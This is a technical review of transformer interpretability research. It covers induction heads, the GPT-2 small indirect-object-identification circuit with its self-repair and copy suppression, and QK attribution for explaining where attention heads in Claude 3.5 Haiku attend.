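Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text, with no change to its weights. They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token.

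"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models, from small one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training. In the larger models this happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, when the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token gets about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads and a visible bump in the training curve appeared in the same window. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the improvement.

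The models' errors also changed on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. The models became better at completing "Dursley" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". This mistake would be expected from the induction rule, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Two interventions went beyond correlation. In one, the team changed the architecture so that each key became a mixture of the current and previous keys:

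k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where s is a learned number between 0 and 1. This gives a head the shifted keys it needs without a previous-token head. One-layer models then showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

The team also performed more than 50,000 ablations. Almost all in-context learning in the small attention-only models depended on induction heads. In small models with MLPs, the heads clearly contributed, but their share was harder to establish because in-context learning could also come from interactions between attention and MLP layers.

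Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 snapshots of each model's training, so the evidence for these models was correlational. They also noted a plausible alternative explanation, which is that models may learn to compose heads in general at this point in training, and induction heads may be only one of the results.

Later experiments provide causal evidence that induction heads matter in real language models, but only for a task that suits induction. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The two smaller models fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences from context, and the largest did much worse than before. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. The broader claim that induction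 heads account for most in-context learning has less support, since other researchers attribute learning a task from a few examples to a different set, function-vector heads.

### A circuit built by hand

The strongest argument about curve detectors came from building them by hand. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) did something similar for induction. They trained a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters on 100 million words of English, then discarded its token vectors, output matrix and vocabulary and trained it again on different English text. After 30 million words, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 70.9, compared with 88.4 for a model that started from random weights. This advantage had to come from the attention and MLP layers.

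To find the cause, the researchers copied parts of the trained model into one with random weights. The first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads together recovered 79 per cent of the advantage. The first layer with six random heads recovered 37 per cent. Replacing the circuit in the trained model with random weights left 6 per cent of the advantage.

They then wrote the circuit by hand, using statistics from the trained model but none of its weights. The previous-token heads show how far the explanation goes. This model represents position by rotating pairs of numbers in the queries and keys, each pair at its own speed. If the query and key are otherwise the same at every position, the score depends only on the distance Δ between the two tokens. The designed score is approximately

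score(Δ) = Σₚ Aₚ cos(θₚ(Δ − 1)) − c

where θₚ is the speed of a fast-rotating pair and Aₚ is its strength. Every cosine is at its largest when Δ = 1, the previous token. The slow pairs barely change over short distances and supply the constant c, which makes the score zero at Δ = 2 and negative just beyond. In one trained head, removing the fast pairs cut the average attention to the previous token from 0.99 to 0.08, and removing the slow pairs cut it to 0.75.

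The handmade induction heads put between 74 and 81 per cent of their attention on the correct token before training. After 30 million words of training, the model with the handmade circuit reached a perplexity of 70.5, matching the full transplant.

This test differs slightly from the one on InceptionV1, in which researchers put the handmade curve detectors into a finished network. Fittschen and colleagues instead used their circuit as a starting point and let training adjust it. The result shows that the structure they described is enough to produce the head start, which shrinks as ordinary models form their own induction heads and is almost gone after 300 million words. Besides the two kinds of head, the circuit includes three first-layer heads that copy the current token and that layer's MLP, which writes the constant vector that the previous-token heads use as query and key.

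### Why induction heads form abruptly

Performance improves suddenly partly because neither half of the circuit is much use alone. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, simplified a two-layer transformer until its training depended mainly on two numbers: δ, the strength of attention to the previous token, and β, the strength of matching. To a first approximation, the benefit near the start of training is proportional to βδ. Raising both numbers from 0.1 to 1 multiplies this product by 100. Both can therefore grow steadily while performance hardly changes, until it suddenly improves. Gibson and colleagues also found weak statistical biases in the training data that push both numbers in the right direction, so learning does not depend on a lucky fluctuation.

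An experiment in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) fits this account. Researchers forced one second-layer head to attend like an induction head throughout training. The model learned quickly from the start, without the usual plateau. The plateau returned as they weakened the forced pattern.

Muşat and colleagues proved that in a simplified model, under idealised assumptions such as weights that start at zero, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. In practice, only three of these account for the induction head, and they always emerge in the same order. The time they take to emerge grows with the square of the context length. Gibson and colleagues derived much slower growth, roughly N/log N for a context of length N, so the exact rate seems to depend on the task and the simplifications.

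For ordinary text, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a simple formula for the number of training updates before induction heads appear:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in each update and C is their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. With 512 sequences, it gives about 780. It held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Repetition in the training text did matter, since induction heads were weaker when fewer passages repeated a pair of tokens.

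Special training examples do not seem to cause the abrupt formation of induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the examples with the most influence on these heads were spread evenly through training. Influential examples from other stages also had an effect when moved into the window where the heads form.

### Rival ways to learn from context

A model can improve with context without using induction. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from different Markov chains, in which each state has fixed probabilities for which state comes next. The models could learn four strategies, and the researchers traced a circuit for each by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average.

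Two of the circuits work on chains that were not in the training data. One counts how often each state has occurred, and the other, an induction head, finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. The remaining two identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence, using either single states or pairs of states, and then retrieve that chain's probabilities from the weights.

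The version that uses pairs also begins with attention to the previous state. An MLP then turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence:

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

A second MLP combines φ with the current state to make the prediction. In a test of this, φ from a sequence produced by one chain was inserted while the model was reading a sequence from another, and the model switched to the first chain's probabilities. This alternative circuit also uses a previous-token head, so finding one is weak evidence of induction.

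Which circuit a model ends up using depends on how varied the training data is and which circuit forms first. Below about 94 chains, the models memorised the chains and formed no induction head. Above that number, they formed an induction head, but memorisation eventually replaced it if there were fewer than roughly 7,000 chains. The lower threshold roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the growth of the induction circuit, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorisation.

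Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, describe two-layer attention-only models that used induction instead of learning a relation. Each model received a ranking of images as neighbouring pairs, such as A > B and B > C, and a question about one of those pairs. The ranking changed every time, so the models had to use the context. They formed an induction circuit that found the matching pair and copied its label. When asked about pairs such as B and D, which the context never compared directly, they did not infer the order. They did better only on pairs that included the first or last item, which always has the same label.

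Copying was enough to answer every training question, so the models did not need to infer anything. When the researchers also trained models on pairs that were not neighbours, those models learned to make the inference. Models first trained to fit linear relationships from examples also learned to make it, and these had diffuse attention and no induction circuit. Induction does detect a relation, which is that the current token has appeared before and another token followed it. This is a narrow kind of relational abstraction, and it can make a broader kind unnecessary during training.

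### Comparison with curve detectors

Induction heads match curve detectors closely on interventions and recurrence of the behaviour, but less closely on readable weights in large models and downstream use.

Elhage and colleagues tested induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. The heads could not rely on which words normally go together, but they still attended to the right places. A head that passes this test may also do other things on ordinary text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one head that passed and also attends to the corresponding word in another language. Another put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, such as a month followed by an animal. These may be cases of one rule, "find something similar and copy what followed", or separate functions of the same head. This evidence came from selected examples,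 so it is weaker than the evidence for curve detectors, which included hand-labelled photographs across a detector's whole range.

How readable the weights are depends on the model. In small attention-only models, the matrix products explain the induction mechanism at least as clearly as the grids of weights explain circuits in InceptionV1. The previous-token head works like a single entry in a convolutional grid because it reads from a fixed distance, but the induction head reads from a distance that depends on the text. In larger models, the products no longer capture everything, because MLPs contribute to the queries and keys. Barez and colleagues describe the mechanism in these models as more complex. Fittschen and colleagues did read the mechanism in a model with MLPs, but that model was small by current standards.

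The interventions on induction heads are as strong as those on curve detectors, and more varied. Within the circuit, induction heads clearly use the output of previous-token heads. In the model that Fittschen and colleagues analysed, ablating both previous-token heads cut one induction head's attention to the correct token from 0.70 to 0.01. It is less clear how the induction head's own output is used. In a two-layer model it goes straight into the prediction, so nothing corresponds to the circle detectors that use curves. The translation head in the large model attends to the right place but does little direct copying, and Olsson and colleagues could only speculate that later layers process its output.

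Induction behaviour recurs more reliably than anyone has shown for curve detectors, but the parts that produce it vary. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same random starting network three times, with different data order and token vectors, and the three models had no induction head in the same place. Different locations alone don't weaken the comparison with convolutional networks, since curve detectors don't need to have the same neuron number in every network either. GPT-2's position-based mechanism is a bigger difference because its weights carry out a different algorithm.

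The heads that make up an induction circuit can also change as a model trains. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active parameters through training. About two-thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit were identifiable within the first 2 per cent of training. But many other early heads later left the circuit, and the early and final sets overlapped by only about a third. Some of the heads that left came to attend mainly to the first token, and ablating them no longer mattered. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and induction still depended on them even though they no longer passed the test for induction heads.

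## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification. It takes several steps, unlike the one simple rule that induction heads apply. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and they traced most of its performance on this task to a circuit of 26 heads.

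The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates filled with random first names, places and objects. In every template, two people appear together and one of them then acts. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time. The main measure was the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the repeated name. It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one.

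### Seven classes of head

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and choosing the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit works in roughly this way. In the example, it proceeds as follows:

| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends to | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | the token before this one was John |
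| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | this name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | the same, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | second "John" | a signal that turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | "Mary" as the next token |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | a push against "Mary" |
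| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | varies | little, unless the name movers are missing |

(The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.)

Later heads in this circuit use the induction heads' output as a signal that "John" is repeated and of where it first occurred. This role is unexpected because, under the usual induction rule, the induction heads would make "went" more likely after the second "John".

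### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues found these heads by starting at the model's output and working backwards with path patching, which they introduced for this purpose. They paired each sentence with one that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the shop, Laura gave a drink to". The second sentence has no repeated name and so no correct answer. To test the connection from one head to a later component, they took these steps:

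1. Run the model on both sentences and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the chosen head its output from the second sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLP layers recompute, and record what the later component would now receive.
3. Run the original sentence once more, feed the later component what step 2 recorded, and let everything after it respond.

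The fall in the logit difference shows how much the model relied on that connection. Without the freezing in step 2, the chosen head could also affect the later component through a third head.

Wang and colleagues first tested the heads' connections to the final output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero). These heads, called name movers, put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name, after the first MLP layer, and multiplied it by each head's OV matrix and the matrix that produces predictions. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, so the researchers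 called them negative name movers.

The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary". Each token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the key at "Mary" cannot contain information about the later repetition of "John". They therefore examined the query at "to", and path patching showed that four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, affect it strongly. When they patched the connections from all four of these "S-inhibition heads" at once, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John".

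The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and not the first, so some earlier head must have written information about the repetition at that position. Wang and colleagues used path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values and found two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Patching into the keys revealed three more heads with less distinct attention patterns. Finally, they patched into the induction heads' keys and found the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. They also looked for the position-based form of induction that earlier research had reported in GPT-2, but found no significant sign of it on this task.

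### What the S-inhibition heads pass on

The S-inhibition heads could turn the name movers away from "John" by passing on the name itself or its position. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues took the four heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserted them into the original run. A sentence with new names in the same arrangement, for example, gives the right position but an irrelevant name. Swapping the first two names gives the right name but the wrong position. The resulting logit difference was close to

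2.31P + 0.99T

where P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it is an unrelated name and −1 if it is the other name. With only the position reversed, the formula gives −1.32 and the experiment gave −0.99. Either value means that the model now prefers "John". With only the name reversed, the measured difference was still 1.77, so position matters more.

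Wang and colleagues expected "position" here to mean mainly the distance between the two occurrences of "John", since adding words to the start of the sentence made no difference, but they left the question open. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the combined output of all the heads in a layer. In layer 5, which contains some of the induction heads, they removed one feature at a time and found three that clearly mattered for the task. All three respond to a repeated name, and their response depends on whether the name first appeared before or after the word "and".

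Kissane and colleagues then tested this idea without the autoencoder. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from another sentence. That sentence had different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept 93 per cent of its logit difference, measured against deleting those outputs altogether. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43 per cent. The distance between the names is therefore not the main signal, although the 43 per cent suggests that the signal may not depend entirely on "and".

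An analysis of whole heads can miss the difference between the two kinds of sentence, because an induction head's attention pattern looks the same on both. Only the features in the head's output distinguish them.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. They ablated every head outside the circuit, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that use the same template but have three unrelated names. This average preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated.

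The faithfulness test compares the average logit difference of the circuit, F(C), with that of the full model, F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads and the less distinct heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. Faithfulness alone would therefore favour the smaller circuit, even though it leaves out heads that affect the answer.

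Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. If one removes the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the model, the two should suffer equally, so this gap should be small for every K:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer and the proposed circuit includes only one. The circuit is faithful, but removing that route breaks the circuit and leaves the model unharmed. Wang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit for this by removing the same heads from the circuit and the model and comparing their scores. The gaps were small when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but when they searched for the worst sets, they found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the full model's score. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common. The smaller circuit did about equally badly in this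 search.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of the model's original score. This threshold is low, and some of the backup heads barely met it.

These scores also depend on the MLP layers, which the researchers left intact. Removing a single MLP layer usually did little harm, but removing all of them after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The 87 per cent is therefore the score of 26 heads plus every MLP in the model, and the role of the MLPs is unexplained.

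### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads had taken over, and the researchers identified eight of them as backup name movers. Four behave much like the original name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to the repeated name.

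Because of this self-repair, an experimenter who only removed the name movers would conclude that they hardly matter, even though they have the largest positive direct effect on the answer in the intact model. An experimenter could also overestimate the importance of heads that normally do little of this work, because a damaged model may depend on them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token with how much that score fell when the head was ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. They found repair in models of several sizes and families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

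Part of the repair requires no other head or neuron to change. Before making its prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S that grows with the length of the vector. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, which lowers the scale to S′ and so enlarges everything that remains:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

With an original score of 10, a head contribution of 0.5 and an S/S′ of 1.02, the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling might account for 30 per cent of self-repair. They traced another part of self-repair to small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components write.

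Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads form because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. But Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

### Copy suppression

The negative name movers looked strange because they work against the correct answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explained one of them, head 10.7 (also written L10H7), by studying it on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the token's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again, and head 10.7 suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. In the name task, the token it suppresses is the correct answer, so the same behaviour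 makes the prediction worse.

The weights show both halves of this rule. McDougall and colleagues built a table from the QK circuit, with a row for each token the model might predict and a column for each token the head might attend to. In 95.7 per cent of rows, the largest entry was in the column for the same token. In the corresponding table for the OV circuit, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most for 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary.

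They then removed everything from the head's output except copy suppression. With D for the average change in the model's predictions (measured as KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions), the share of the head's effect that they explained is

1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole head ablated)

On web text, suppression explained 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on the output. This result is much broader than any Wang and colleagues had for a single head, but it leaves out the head's indirect effects and doesn't explain exactly when the suppression is strong or weak.

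Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair. Once the name movers are removed, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 per cent of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads. The backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers are no longer copying it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nearly all such compensation has the same form. In their account, the compensating parts already oppose a signal in the intact model, and ablation merely releases that opposition. They varied the strength λ of the signal, from 1 in the normal model through 0, where it favours neither answer, to −1, where it favours the wrong one. A later component's contribution to the correct answer was then roughly

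E(λ) = b + γλ

where b and γ are fixed numbers for that component. If b is 0.2 and γ is −0.5, the component contributes −0.3 normally and 0.2 once the signal is gone. It seems to have switched to helping, yet it followed the same rule throughout.

Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach in the name circuit fitted this rule, all seven with negative γ. Most of their evidence comes from a different task, in which four larger models judged whether statements were true or false. On that task, rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated for ordinary text. The rule may hold widely, but two tasks are not enough to show that self-repair has a single cause.

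### What passes between the heads

Path patching shows that one head affects another, but not which part of its output does so. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked for the signals themselves. They split each head's QK matrix into 64 pairs of directions by singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Leaving aside constant terms, the attention score becomes

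score(i, j) = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

Each term multiplies the component along uₖ of the vector at the reading position by the component along vₖ of the vector at the position being read, then scales the product by σₖ, the strength of the pair. When a head attended strongly to one position, a few large positive terms, often only two or three, usually accounted for its score, and the rest roughly cancelled out.

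The number of pairs of directions each head uses fits its function. Previous-token head 4.11 relies mainly on one pair, which is plausible for a head that only has to recognise a neighbouring position. Duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many pairs because it has to compare whole token identities.

Starting from the three name movers, Franco and Crovella then checked which earlier heads had written along the important directions, and repeated the process from those heads. This took only one ordinary run of the model per sentence, without altered sentences or ablation, so self-repair could not distort the trace. After they kept only the most frequent connections, 52 per cent of the heads in their trace belonged to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, and the trace recovered 69 per cent of that circuit. The trace also contained active heads that Wang and colleagues had not discussed. One of these,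 head 2.8, attends to the verb (such as "gave") and feeds both a previous-token head and an S-inhibition head.

To test the connections, the researchers subtracted the signal from the residual stream or added more of it. Subtracting it nearly always hurt the model's performance on the task, and adding more generally improved it, although these edits typically changed the length of the vector by less than 1 per cent. They compared these edits with edits along random directions from the same head. The method ignores MLPs and follows only heads that put more than half their attention on one position. It still makes the connections more like those in InceptionV1, because the directions come from trained weights, although which directions matter depends on the sentence.

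### Comparison with the InceptionV1 circuits

Olah's team started with neurons whose meaning seemed clear and examined the weights between them, whereas Wang and colleagues started with a behaviour and searched for the parts of the model that produced it. Wang and colleagues used sentences that all had much the same form.

Only head 10.7 has been studied on ordinary data with care comparable to that given to curve detectors. For the other heads, the main evidence from outside the name-completion task comes from repeated sequences of random tokens. On these sequences, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and the main induction and duplicate-token heads behaved as their names suggest. Most of the name movers and backup heads also raised the score of the correct next token, so "name mover" is probably too narrow a description.

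The weights explain only part of the circuit. They show that the name movers copy names and that head 10.7 suppresses what it attends to. Wang and colleagues did not check in the weights whether the duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens, or whether the induction heads use the mechanism known from small models. They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

The interventions are more convincing. Reversing the position signal reversed the model's answer, as the explanation predicts. The circuit also suggests that repeating the correct name as well as the wrong one could fool the model. When Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part in which John gives her something, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was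 about John. They conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. The large gap in the completeness test is a more serious weakness.

The evidence for this circuit is strongest on downstream use, and it goes further than the evidence for the curve circuits. The researchers found each main class of head through its effect on a later one, tracing a chain from the words of the sentence to the predicted name.

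Evidence that parts of this circuit recur in other models is mixed. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in the larger GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the heads that deliver the answer. They replaced heads' outputs at the last word with outputs from a sentence that had a different answer, and found the fewest heads they had to replace for the model to give that other answer more than 90 per cent of the time. It took three heads in GPT-2 small, but two in each of five models that had the same design and differed from one another only in their random starting point.

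The number of heads needed varied more across ten training runs of a Pythia model. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, three needed three, and the smallest set found in the remaining run had five. All ten models were at least 91 per cent accurate. In one run, the share of sentences on which the best single head could carry the answer fell from 93 to 29 per cent during training, while accuracy stayed at 94 per cent or above.

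The information that the heads exchange may recur across models more reliably than the heads do. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes a small set of directions for this task in each of six models, including LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. Reversing the signal along those directions reversed the answer in all six. In five of them, removing the directions at both the repeated name and the last word brought performance close to chance, but removing them at only one of those places left the models still able to tell the two names apart well.

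## Explaining where a head attends

Wang and colleagues showed that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small attend to the second "John", but they could not explain why. Attribution graphs, a newer kind of circuit diagram, also didn't explain at first why heads attend where they do. An attribution graph traces how a language model produces one output. Researchers at Anthropic build it by replacing the model's MLP layers with transcoders, networks that approximate an MLP layer using few active features. The features are the nodes, and an edge shows how much one feature contributed to a later feature or to the prediction.

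A transcoder works within a single position, so every edge between two positions runs through attention heads. To keep the edges simple, the researchers freeze the attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues did, so the graph doesn't show why each head attends where it does.

Kamath and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, so the model predicted the name because it attended to it. The graph doesn't explain how the model picked this word out of all the earlier ones, which is the difficult step. The omission is worse for a multiple-choice question. Heads that copy the letter "B" into the answer could have copied "A" or "C" in the same way, so choosing where to attend amounts to choosing the answer.

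Kamath and colleagues write that the missing information makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts. Some newer work still freezes attention. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] but leaves to future research the question of why the model attends where it does.

### Pairs of features

The solution that Kamath and colleagues propose is QK attribution. It starts from a sparse autoencoder's description of the residual stream at each position i:

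xᵢ = Σₘ zₘ(i) dₘ + b + eᵢ

Here dₘ is the direction of feature m, zₘ(i) is its strength at that position, b is a constant vector (the bias), and eᵢ is the error, the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Putting this into the formula for the attention score and multiplying out gives

score(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ zₘ(i) zₙ(j) (dₘᵀ W_QK dₙ) + terms that involve b or e

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the reading position with one feature at the position being read. The terms add up to the score, so a researcher can rank them by size to see which pairs contributed most.

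Here is a made-up example for the second "Aunt" attending to "Sally", with the strength of each feature in brackets:

| Feature at "Aunt" | Feature at "Sally" | Weight between them | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "Aunt" (2) | name of an aunt or uncle (3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| the word "Aunt" (2) | any name (2) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| sadness (1) | name of an aunt or uncle (3) | 0 | 0 |
| sadness (1) | any name (2) | −0.1 | −0.2 |

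The score is 3.6. If nine other positions each score 0, softmax gives "Sally" an attention weight of 0.80. Deleting the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" would lower the score to 0.6 and the weight to 0.17, and a researcher can test that prediction in the model.

The weight between two features is a fixed number, and its formula multiplies a direction, a matrix and another direction, like the formula for an edge in InceptionV1. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, an earlier attempt at the same problem, argues that looking for the largest weights without using prompts would mislead. The weights don't show how strong the features usually are or whether the two ever occur in the same text, and a pair whose features never appear together contributes nothing, however large its weight.

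### Which heads carry a connection

Knowing why a head attended to "Sally" is useful only if that head helped to produce the answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate head loadings, which divide each edge of the graph among the heads that carried it. For an edge from feature s to feature t, the loading of one head is

loading = z_s z_t (d_tᵀ W_OV d_s) × a

where a is the head's attention weight from the position of t to the position of s. Suppose a "Sally" feature has a strength of 2, a "say Sally" feature has a strength of 3, and the OV weight between them is 0.5. With an attention weight of 0.80, the loading is 2.4. With a weight of 0.17, it is 0.51.

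This works only for edges between neighbouring layers. Across more layers, information can pass through one head after another, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. With ten heads per layer, three layers allow 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 routes, because in each layer the information can pass through any one of the heads or skip them all. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and cannot involve a chain of heads. Several heads in that layer may still contribute to the same edge.

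The drawback is that contributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so some edges may be hard to interpret or hold only for one prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried autoencoders on the attention outputs and multi-token transcoders in place of the attention layers. In both cases, errors built up from layer to layer. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes another approach, by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, that includes learned attention units as separate nodes in its graphs. These graphs are available for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B.

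### Finding "Sally"

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their QK attributions suggest that they combine two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle.

The second search requires "Sally" to be marked as an aunt's name, and Kamath and colleagues traced this mark to an earlier group of heads. These heads attend from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt" and turn an "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature. They act like the previous-token head in literal induction, but where they attend does not seem to depend on position alone. Most of their attention score comes from a "first name" feature at "Sally" paired with a "title preceding name" feature at "Aunt", which also responds to words like "Mr".

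To test the explanation, the researchers picked the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. They scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" up or down only in these heads' QK circuits. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The edit did not change the OV circuits, so the heads would still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it.

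Up to a tenth of a model's heads is a large share to edit for one repeated name. Kamath and colleagues suspect the number is high because of self-repair, in which later heads attend to "Sally" when the edited ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to edit fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. This supports their explanation, though they did not study the compensation further.

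A variant of the prompt shows that one head can use several matches at once. After "Aunt Mary Sue", the model completes a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the reading position pairs with a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue", and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature pairs with the same feature at "Sue". The cross pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little. In a table of contributions with the query features as rows and the key features as columns, the large numbers would therefore lie on the diagonal:

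| | token after "Mary" | name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | large | small |
| name of an aunt or uncle | small | large |

A head that compared only one query direction with one key direction could not produce this table, because large values on the diagonal would force large values elsewhere. The table has a rank of at least 2, so the head makes at least two separate comparisons. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification. The same heads also have a general bias towards names, which comes from the constant term in the query and does not depend on the reading position.

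### Opposites in French and English

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The original attribution graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness. The researchers guessed that special heads reverse the meaning of what they copy, but they could not confirm this or explain what would determine when such heads act.

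The head loadings were concentrated in a small group of heads. "Opposite" features at the reading position and "adjective" features at "petit" both increase these heads' attention to "petit". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in the queries, "grand" became much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" or synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

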